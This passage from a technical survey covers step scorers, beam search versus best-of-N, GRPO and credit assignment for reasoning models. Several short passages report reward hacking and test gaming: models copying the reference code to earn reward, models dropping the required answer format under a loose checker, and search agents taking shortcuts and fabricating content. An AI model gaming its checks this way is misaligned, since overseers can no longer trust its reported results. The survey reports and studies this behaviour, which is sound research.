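| Training labels of the scorer | Best-of-N, average for N from 8 to 128 | Beam search, 16 candidates per step | 32 candidates | 48 candidates |
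|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments of steps | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Final outcomes | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Both, with Gan and colleagues' method | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The scorer in the first row was good at picking a complete trace, but beam search with the same scorer did worse than a single sample. Even the best scorer did only about as well in beam search as in best-of-N. The two tests aren't matched for computation, so small differences between them mean little, but the mismatch can't easily explain a drop of 14 to 16 points.

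*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar failure on 23 mathematical reasoning problems. Beam search and the other tree searches used more compute than best-of-N and did no better, and the PRM's scores became less reliable later in the derivation. Joo and Klabjan's theory assumes the opposite, that scores become less noisy closer to the answer.

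Whether beam search beats best-of-N may depend on trace length. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on MATH500 with a budget of 64. The last two models in the table learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long reasoning traces.

| Model | One sample | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
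| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

Beam search did better for all four ordinary models and worse for both reasoning models. The reasoning models' longer traces require more selections, which would produce this pattern. But the PRM may also have been trained on few traces with false starts and corrections like theirs.

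### Why the highest score is inflated

Even in a single selection, a candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the scorer made a large error in its favor. The largest error grows with the number of candidates. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use this to set a limit on how many candidates a search should compare.

They assume that each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Of n candidates, exactly one is correct, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by D. The correct candidate's error averages zero, but the best of the n − 1 wrong candidates has the benefit of the largest of n − 1 errors. For large n, that largest error averages about

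s × √(2 ln(n − 1))

On average, the correct candidate stays ahead only if D is larger than this. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n < 1 + exp(D² / (2s²))

The exponential makes the limit very sensitive to the scorer's quality. In Dalal and colleagues' searches, a beam of width k compares k² candidates at each step, which gives the last column.

| D/s | exp(D²/2s²) | Limit on n | Widest useful beam |
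|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 4 |

A beam width of 1 involves no selection, so a scorer whose errors are as large as the quality gap would be useless for search.

Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as cautious, and it is even more cautious than it looks, for two reasons. First, the square-root formula overstates the largest error when there are few candidates. For 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33 s, but the true average is about 1.74 s. Second, and more importantly, the formula assumes a single correct candidate, so every candidate the search adds is wrong and can only make the choice harder. In practice, some of the added candidates will be correct. If D equals s and a quarter of the candidates are correct, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 55% of the time with 4 candidates and 67% with 16, even though the formula puts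 the limit below 3 candidates.

If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, then drawing more candidates from the same source and taking the top one can't lower accuracy in a single selection. So when a wider search does lower accuracy, random error alone is unlikely to be the cause. More plausibly, the candidates with the very highest scores are correct less often than those with moderately high scores, perhaps because the scorer overrates a certain kind of wrong step.

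### The test on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They compared two scorers, a PRM called Math-Shepherd and perplexity, which here measures how much probability the model assigned to its own text so far.

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
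| Qwen2.5-7B | perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

The choice of scorer clearly matters, and the model's own confidence did not help it choose steps. But the experiment doesn't test the formula's numbers, because Dalal and colleagues inferred the limit from the accuracies without measuring D or s. All three models did best with the PRM at the largest width tested, so those results also show no turning point. Wider searches required too much computation, since a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one GPU. The baseline is also weak because it is a single trace rather than a majority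 vote using the same amount of computation.

Dalal and colleagues also examined the 25 cases where the single trace was right and the width-4 search was wrong. In all of them, the wrong path had the higher perplexity-based score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search selects paths with high scores, so its paths would probably also score higher when it corrected a wrong answer.

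They suggest checking the margin between the two best candidates, which requires no answer key. In one subject, the margin was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. But a small margin does no harm if both candidates are correct, so it is more useful to follow their other suggestion and compare width 2 with width 1 on a few problems with known answers before trying anything wider.

### Valid steps and useful steps

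A scorer can estimate whether the steps so far are valid or whether they will lead to the answer, and a step can rate well on one measure and poorly on the other. In the counting problem, "100 is a perfect square" is true but doesn't help solve the problem. "Roughly a third of the numbers, plus a fifth, minus the overlap" sets up the right method, even though it is imprecise.

Formal proof shows most clearly how a valid step can differ from a promising one. Suppose we want to prove in Lean that 6 is even. We apply the true rule that every multiple of 4 is even, which leaves us to prove that 6 is a multiple of 4. Lean accepts this step because the rule is correct, but the remaining goal is false, so we can't finish the proof that way. A proof search therefore needs some way besides the proof checker to judge whether valid steps are promising.

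A PRM's training labels largely determine what it estimates. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people judged each step and stopped at the first error. Math-Shepherd's labels instead depend on whether sampled continuations reach the correct answer, so they are closer to prefix value. Gan and colleagues trained their scorer on human step labels, on final outcomes, and on both. They tested it in beam search and on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning.

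| Training labels | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Outcome labels made the scorer slightly worse at finding errors but almost 10 points better at guiding a search. Some of the difference may come from the data, because the two sets of labels cover different traces and the usual mixture contains three outcome-labelled traces for each step-labelled one. Still, it would be a mistake to choose a scorer for guiding a search by how well it finds errors.

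### Three scorers for unfinished reasoning

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a conditional reward model. It estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes the correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The score of a prefix is the probability that no step so far has done so:

Sₜ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

One bad step lowers the score of everything after it, which is an improvement on scoring each step separately. But Sₜ leaves out the risk of later errors, so it differs from the prefix value. Under the model's own assumptions, the prefix value is Sₜ times the probability that no later step goes wrong. A prefix with a score of 0.9 and a 50% chance of finishing without a later error has a value of 0.45, while one with a score of 0.8 and a 90% chance has a value of 0.72. Beam search would wrongly rank the first prefix higher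 because it compares only their scores so far.

The score can also never rise, so it has no way to register a correction. Gan and colleagues' method, reasoning state propagation, adds one. For each step it estimates a break probability, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability, that the step fixes an existing error. The probability that the reasoning is currently valid is then

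new validity = old validity × (1 − break) + (1 − old validity) × repair

If the old validity is 0.9, the break probability 0.05 and the repair probability 0.6, the new validity is 0.855 + 0.06 = 0.915. Without the repair term, it would be 0.855. Removing repair from the model lowered beam search accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9%.

The third scorer rates a prefix by how much it helps a model solve the problem. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, define the gain of a prefix as a model's success rate when it continues from the prefix minus its success rate from scratch. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and 70% of the time with the prefix, the gain is 0.3. They averaged the gains across a group of small models and trained the scorer on 280,000 comparisons between prefixes for the same problem.

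Subtracting a model's success rate when starting from scratch does not affect the choice among prefixes, because that rate is the same for every prefix of a problem. A single model's gains therefore rank prefixes exactly as its prefix values do. The method is distinctive because it uses several models and compares prefixes only within a problem. The average of several small models may not match the prefix value for the model doing the search, but it depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

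Zhou, Cao and Ye ran beam search with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 and varied the number of samples, N.

| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| PQM, trained to rank prefixes by value | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| Gain-based scorer | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

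The first row is the clearest case of a wider search doing harm. The harm appears with 100 samples, far more than the 16 candidates in the MR-BEN test, which also used Math-Shepherd labels. At that size, the ordinary PRM must have been giving its top scores to prefixes that were worse than average.

This collapse does not always happen. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with the base version of the same Llama model, an ordinary PRM stayed between 37.9% and 40.1% as N rose from 4 to 100. It is also hard to say which scorer is best, because each of the three papers finds that its own method does best overall. In Gan and colleagues' tests, a conditional reward model with added outcome labels did worse in beam search than a simple scorer trained on outcomes. In Zhou, Cao and Ye's table, the ordinary PRM and the conditional reward model learned from different data than the gain-based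 scorer. The comparison with PQM is cleaner because it used the same pool of prefixes, and the gain-based scorer was ahead by 15 to 21 points.

### Selecting more cautiously

Another approach is to keep the scorer and trust it less. Joo and Klabjan's method, maximin search, assumes that the scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes. If the beam fills up with near-copies of one prefix, a single error can ruin all of them. The method therefore chooses the set of prefixes with the highest value of

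sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, including each prefix with itself)

where B reflects how wrong the scorer might be. Under the assumption, this is the lowest total quality that the set could have.

Suppose the beam has room for two prefixes and B is 0.5. Two near-copies that each score 0.9 have four similarities of about 1, including each prefix's similarity to itself, so their value is 1.8 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.8. Replacing one of them with a completely different prefix that scores 0.7 leaves only two similarities of 1 and raises the value to 1.6 − 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.89, so the search keeps the different prefix despite its lower score.

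Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small models. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 traces | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 traces | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 traces | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 traces | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The gains are fairly small but consistent, and the method adds well under 1% to the running time. Joo and Klabjan's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search, but it depends heavily on AIME, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling.

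They also added random noise to the scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced beam search's accuracy by 12.7% and maximin search's by 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. If the original scores lie between 0 and 1, as is usual for PRMs, noise of that size hides most of the differences between them. In that case, much of maximin's accuracy must come from keeping varied prefixes, and a search that chose varied prefixes without any scorer would be a useful baseline.

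Park, Greenewald and colleagues instead adjust how many candidates the search generates. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This is 44 when p is 0.1 but only 2 when p is 0.9, so if the scorer overestimates p, the search will stop far too soon. PRMs do overestimate it. When R1-Qwen-7B worked on 60 AIME problems, a leading PRM's scores had an average calibration error of about 0.51 on a standard measure. Retraining the PRM's output layer to predict the success rates of sampled continuations, along with a cautious lower bound, reduced the error to 0.07.

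Calibration is used here to set the amount of search, not to rank candidates better. On the AIME problems, R1-Qwen-7B solved 14.1% with one sample, 26.7% with best-of-64 and 13.3% (8 problems) with ordinary beam search. Adaptive beam search solved 31.7% (19 problems) with less than half as many generations as ordinary beam search. Using fewer candidates may have helped because it gave the PRM fewer chances to pick a bad step with an inflated score. Running ordinary beam search with equally few candidates would test this. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, adaptive beam search did worse than ordinary beam search, solving 18.3% against 21.7%.

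### Rejecting a step before it is finished

Search takes a lot of computation. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) reduce it by applying the PRM partway through each step and immediately dropping low-scoring candidates. They report that this cuts computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy. The PRM's score after 64 tokens correlated above 0.9 with its score for the full step.

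That correlation shows that the PRM's partial and full scores tend to agree, which is all the method needs to imitate an ordinary beam search. It doesn't show that either score predicts a correct answer. In Cheshmi and colleagues' simple model, each score is a sum of independent token scores, and the correlation between the score for the first τ tokens and the score for all L tokens is √(τ/L). The formula would hold even if every token score were noise, because both sums include the first τ tokens.

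The guarantee is also weak at realistic search sizes. The probability of dropping the best of N candidates is at most (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4σ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected score and any other's, and σ is the noise. With 64 candidates and a gap of twice the noise, this bound is about 23, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when the gap exceeds about four times the noise.

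### The guarantee behind Martingale Foresight Sampling

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Martingale Foresight Sampling*, offer a stronger-sounding reason for dropping paths that fall behind. At each step, their method simulates several short continuations of each path. The path's score is the probability that the model assigns to these continuations, and the value of a step is the increase in that score. The search drops a path when

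best score − path's score ≥ average score + λ × standard deviation of the scores

and stops searching when no step promises a further increase. The surviving paths then run to the end and vote.

The justification depends on the assumption that good paths form a submartingale, a process whose expected next value is at least as high as its current one. If the best path tends to rise and another doesn't, the gap between them tends to grow. Li and colleagues conclude that a path that has fallen far enough behind has a provably small chance of catching up.

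Prefix value is a martingale, so it has no such upward drift on any path. Suppose the leading path has a prefix value of 0.7 and another has 0.5. The gap of 0.2 does not tend to widen. If both paths run to the end, the trailing one will be correct half the time and the only correct one 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3). Dropping it may still be a sensible use of limited computation, but the loss is not guaranteed to be small. If the leader is ahead partly because its score was inflated, the gap will tend to shrink.

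The score in this method is the model's confidence in its own continuations, which could drift upward even though prefix value doesn't. Even if it does, the proof would still be incomplete, because it relies on Doob's inequality, which limits how often a submartingale climbs above a given level. Applied to the gap between two paths, the inequality limits how often a path falls far behind, but not how often a path that is already far behind recovers.

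The evidence for an upward drift is also weak. Li and colleagues report an average step value of −0.458 on correct paths and −1.027 on incorrect ones. They describe the correct paths as having positive drift, although both numbers are negative. Grouping paths by whether they end correctly would create such a gap even without any drift. The printed rule also doesn't seem to match the experiments. Under the rule, a larger λ should make the search drop fewer paths, but in the experiments it reduced computation.

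Even so, the method averaged 60.2% on six benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier method of this type, and used about a third less computation. Without the path-dropping rule, accuracy on ReClor fell from 65.2% to 61.4%. A single ordinary trace averaged 44.9%, but the search used about 33 times as much computation. Since the method ends in a vote, the natural comparison is a majority vote over about 33 ordinary traces, which the main results don't include.

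## Training on the final result alone

Pruning, early answering and step-level search all require judging unfinished reasoning. Training can avoid this by using only the outcome reward at the end of each trace as feedback.

### From eight checked answers to one update

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns outcome rewards into an update in four steps:

1. Sample a group of traces for one problem from the current model.
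2. Give each trace its outcome reward, 1 or 0.
3. Compute each trace's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Adjust the weights so that every token of a trace becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a push proportional to the advantage.

Suppose two of eight traces are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct trace gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so if all eight traces opened with the same words, their effects on the probabilities of those words would cancel.

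| Correct traces out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

The group average replaces the critic used in older methods. A critic is typically as large as the model being trained, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that leaving it out roughly halves the memory and compute that training needs.

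### A wrong trace with a sound opening

An incorrect trace of 12,000 tokens from the group with two correct answers might be sound for its first 9,000 tokens and go wrong only after that. Every token still gets −0.58, so three-quarters of the tokens that the update makes less likely belong to sound reasoning. The update hardly changes the probability of tokens that the model was almost certain to write, such as the digits of a routine sum. It has more effect where the model could easily have written something else, and in the first 9,000 tokens that includes good decisions, such as picking the right method.

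Suppose the sound opening had raised the chance of success from 25% to 50%. If the model writes many traces with this opening, and the group's average and standard deviation stay fixed, half the traces end correct and get +1.73, and half get −0.58. The average push on the opening is therefore +0.58. An opening that lowered the chance to 10% would get −0.35 on average. Over many traces, the push has the right sign even though nobody has judged the opening itself.

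The same holds for later steps. Suppose, after the sound opening, the model is equally likely to take a step that leads to success 40% of the time or one that does so 60% of the time. Their average pushes are +0.35 and +0.81. Both are positive, but the probabilities of the possible next steps must add up to 1, so the model shifts toward the better one. For a single problem, the average update points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each problem counts. Real training runs often deviate slightly from this direction because they limit the size of each update and penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model.

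### How slowly the average settles

Suppose one step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. With n traces that contain the step and n that don't, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(2 × 0.25/n). It takes 5,000 traces of each kind to reduce this error to one percentage point, half the true difference. At 12,000 tokens per trace, the 10,000 traces total 120 million tokens.

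Gains of two points are probably common in long traces. The squared changes in prefix value sum to at most 0.25 on average. If a trace has 500 equally important steps, a typical step therefore changes the prefix value by at most about √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points.

Training updates the model without first establishing statistical significance, so the updates contain the same noise. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, describes a large run of this kind. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates with 512 traces each, about 5.3 million traces in all. But each question came up only 1.6 times on average, with 16 traces each time, or about 26 traces per question. That is far too few to assess a small step that is specific to one question. Such a run can instead learn habits that recur across thousands of questions, such as checking a result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's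 traces did become longer and more reflective during training, although the reward covered only the correctness and format of the response.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. In one setup Zhang describes, software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an agent makes one fatal mistake on turn 3, the dozens of correct actions that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

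### When every trace fails

If all eight traces fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from perhaps 96,000 tokens of reasoning. This happens 66% of the time on a problem that the model solves in 5% of its attempts, and 92% of the time on one it solves in 1%. The model also learns nothing when all eight traces succeed.

One remedy, dynamic sampling, discards such groups and tries other problems. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small Qwen3 models, counting the discarded tokens toward the total. At equal token use, dynamic sampling was 1.8 percentage points less accurate than plain GRPO.

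Choosing problems before generating anything worked better. A small predictor estimated the model's chance of success from its hidden state at the end of the problem text, and training used mostly problems with a chance near 50%. This raised accuracy by 1.7 and 0.8 points on two of six models, with no significant gain on the other four. The share of useful groups rose in every setting, but accuracy improved mainly where the model failed more than half the time. On the model with the larger gain, doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO worked just as well, and after twice as much training the advantage had mostly disappeared. Useless groups therefore seem to hurt training less than one would expect from their number, at least when the model solves many of the other problems.

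A final reward can also give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards for the final answer. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when the test also scored exact matches. A reward for overlapping words did better, perhaps because it can rank eight answers that are all slightly wrong.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

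DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known success of this approach. It started from a base model and learned without human-written demonstrations of reasoning. Simple rules checked the answer and the format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting.

DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning, either to score steps or to score outcomes, because it had found that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model would also take a lot of compute and complicate the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, DeepSeek tried process reward models early on but gave them up, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether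 it is correct. The later DeepSeek-R1 used a learned model of human preferences for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

An outcome reward requires only problems with checkable answers, not step labels. It also leaves more computation for learning. Singh and colleagues compared it with a method that scores steps by sampling continuations, using the same number of tokens for both. Training with the outcome reward fit in 584 updates instead of 50, and accuracy ended 14.3 points higher.

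DeepSeek still used GRPO in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training separate specialists for different domains. Rules or test cases checked answers to tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model itself graded complete attempts against written criteria, and training improved both its grading and its answers. In the last stage, more than ten specialists taught a single model, which wrote its own traces and learned to match the teachers' next-token probabilities at every position. The final model therefore got feedback on every token from teachers that had learned from rewards for complete attempts.

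An outcome reward is harder to game than a learned scorer, but it still depends on how well the check works. *Kevin* (2025) reports on models that learned to write fast code for graphics processors. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When all the other attempts failed, the copies were probably the only ones to earn a reward. A single such copy in a group of eight attempts would get an advantage of +2.65. A stronger model copied less but still left the hardest parts of the program unchanged, until the researchers gave such answers a reward of zero.

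Loose checks can also change how models format their answers. Singh and colleagues' default checker accepted answers written outside the required box, and the models gradually stopped using the box. A strict checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

These tricks were visible in the answers, but two miscounts that cancel would not be. If version A of the counting problem reached 47 that way, GRPO would reinforce both miscounts. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) found that an outcome reward allowed search agents to take shortcuts and make things up. Adding rewards based on detailed criteria raised average scores by 2.6 to 8.0 points.

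### What theory says about the price

Several theoretical results compare a learner that sees a reward after each of H steps with one that sees only the total at the end. The measure is the number of traces each needs to find a nearly optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing each next step).

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, when learning from a fixed set of traces with good coverage, seeing only totals raises the number of traces needed by at most a polynomial in H. Good coverage means that every situation a better policy would reach, and every choice it would make there, appears reasonably often in the data.

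The learner fits step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Overrating an early step and underrating a later one can leave the total for one trace unchanged. But if other traces reach the same situation by different routes, the wrong step rewards will not add up to their totals. This check works only if situations recur. In a language model, the situation is the whole text so far, which almost never recurs in a long trace. Jia and colleagues note that the data must then cover whole traces, which is a much harder condition to meet.

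Suppose a better policy makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of 20 points, while the right choice appears in the data 50% of the time. If the same situations recur regardless of earlier choices, the better policy makes each right choice only 1.8 times as often as it appears in the data. If every history counts as a separate situation, the better policy takes the fully correct path 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as often as that path appears in the data.

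*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data. If a single mixture of situations can represent what any candidate policy would encounter, learning from total rewards alone takes about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, where H is the number of steps per attempt. Without that condition, the gap can be exponential. In the paper's two-step example, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown reward parameters when the learner sees step rewards, but exponentially when it sees only totals. With totals alone, the example is as hard as a known problem in which almost every attempt gets the same score.

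Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when a fixed dataset gives only the total reward for each trace. If the data cover the best policy's choices and the objective is the sum of the step rewards, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² traces with total rewards, compared with H³/ε² with step rewards, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about 20 times as many traces, and no algorithm can avoid the increase.

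These sums are an awkward fit for reasoning when the only reward is for a correct final answer, because the step rewards would be a row of zeros followed by a 1 or a 0, which gives the learner no new information. Labels marking whether each step is valid provide a different kind of information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that, if no step is redundant, these labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a verifier, a model that only judges derivations, by a factor of roughly H/ln H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, the factor is 6.7.

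Emadi (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Critical Horizon* that long reasoning does not meet Jia and colleagues' conditions. In Emadi's model, each step blurs the effects of earlier ones, so the signal from an early step fades exponentially. In a factory example where each step keeps 85% of the signal, 10,000 final inspections are enough to assess the last 47 steps, and doubling the inspections adds only about four more steps. How fast the signal fades in real traces has to be measured. When Liao and colleagues changed one number at the start of a trace, final accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so in that case the signal had not faded much.

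### Twenty steps that must all be right

Ren and Xie also prove a much worse bound for tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. Even with good coverage of individual choices, getting within 1/8 of the best possible success rate can take at least 2^(H−2) traces, which is 262,144 for H = 20.

A combination lock with 20 dials shows why the final result alone can be a weak training signal. Each dial has two positions, and the lock opens only if all 20 are right. If the data consist of random settings, each position appears in about half of them, so the data cover the individual choices very well. But only one setting in 1,048,576 opens the lock, and a failure gives almost no information about which dials were wrong. If each dial were labeled right or wrong, a single setting would reveal the whole combination, because every wrong dial must belong in its other position.

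A pretrained model doesn't start from random settings. The table shows the effect of getting each of the 20 steps right more often, assuming the steps are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that all 20 are right | Traces per success | Chance that all 8 in a group fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 91% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 8.2 | 35% |
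| 95% | 35.8% | 2.8 | 3% |

When each step has a 90% chance of being right, the difficulty is mostly gone. A trace never succeeds if a given step goes wrong, but succeeds 13.5% of the time if that step goes right. In 260 traces, the step goes wrong about 26 times. If it had no effect on the result, there would be only about a 3% chance of all 26 of those traces failing. The same 260 traces provide evidence about all 20 steps, although the learner has to recognise the same step when the model words it differently.

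The third column also shows how well a pretrained model covers whole traces. A policy that produced only the model's correct traces, in their original proportions, would always succeed. If the model solves the problem with probability p, this policy would produce each correct trace 1/p times as often as the model does. For a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, that ratio is only 4, however long the traces are. Pretrained models therefore meet the coverage condition on problems they already solve fairly often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's starting accuracy of 15.6% suggests that this was true of at least some AIME problems.

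Real reasoning tolerates more errors than the lock, because models repair some of their mistakes and some wrong steps don't affect the answer. But on a problem that the model almost never solves, the ratio is very large and nearly every group fails. Training on final answers then has nothing to reinforce until the model improves through other problems or gets a signal from within the trace.

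## Giving individual steps their own credit in training

To get a signal from within the trace, a developer has to estimate how much each step helped. The natural measure is the change in prefix value across the step:

credit of step t = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and one of its traces goes like this:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
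| 1. Restates the problem | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the right method | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| 3. Does a routine calculation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4. Miscounts | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 5. Gives a wrong answer | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The credits add up to −0.40, which is the outcome (0) minus the success rate at the start (0.40). GRPO would give that same −0.40 to every step, before dividing by the standard deviation.

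Over many traces, GRPO's uniform credit still pushes the model in the right direction. Of all the traces that begin with steps 1 and 2, 80% end correct and get +0.60, and 20% end wrong and get −0.40. The average is +0.40, the same as the credit of step 2. Step credit removes noise by giving step 2 its +0.40 even in this trace, where a later miscount made the answer wrong. The practical question is whether estimating the credits takes less compute than generating enough traces to average the noise away.

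Many methods that score steps measure something other than this credit. In a survey, Zhang warns against merging several quantities into one number called "credit". Predicted success is the chance that the trace will reach a correct answer, plausibility is how reasonable a step looks, and causal contribution is how much the step changed the result compared with a stated alternative. Step 3 looks plausible and the predicted success after it is 0.80, but the step contributed nothing. The change in prefix value is a causal contribution measured against what the model would usually write at that point.

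### What a critic fails to learn

PPO, the method that GRPO simplified, uses a critic to estimate prefix values. At every token, the critic is trained to predict the final outcome of the trace. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the outcome minus the critic's prediction at that point. After a fatal error, a good critic would already predict failure, so the later tokens would get almost no blame.

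In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) tested how good such critics are. They trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and GSM8K, and estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 continuations. For the larger model on MATH, they also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. The critic stayed near the 20% success rate expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

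The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which is a good score on a standard measure of critic training. But that measure pools all the problems, so a critic, like the probe that Bulut rebuilt, can score well by recognizing which problems are hard. The critics' errors also grew later in the trace. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critics memorized familiar openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that follows.

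Estimates from only nine continuations picked the best of the five steps with high accuracy. It therefore seems unlikely that the main reason was that the steps were about equally good, which would have made any ranking close to random.

### Replacing the critic with continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations. It cuts each training trace between steps, has the current model finish each prefix nine times, and uses the share of correct endings as the prefix's value. Every token in a step then gets the change in value across that step as its credit. The model doesn't train on the continuations. Even with one continuation per prefix, the update is right on average, though noisy. Accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

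VinePPO's updates took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates for the larger model and 9 times fewer for the smaller one, so it needed about 1.5 and 3 times less time overall, respectively. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which matters when good problems are scarce.

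VinePPO also beat GRPO, but both methods had 64 traces per question in that comparison, and the continuations used to score steps were not counted. When Singh and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of tokens, training on outcomes alone ended far ahead of scoring steps by continuations. The two results are compatible if the step scores are useful but take many tokens to produce.

The computation required also rises steeply with the number of steps. With nine continuations per cut, a ten-step trace requires about as many extra tokens as 40 complete traces. A 500-step trace would require about as many as 2,200 complete traces, or 27 million tokens if each complete trace is 12,000 tokens long. A developer could cut long traces into fewer segments, but then every step in a segment gets the same credit.

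### Repairing the critic

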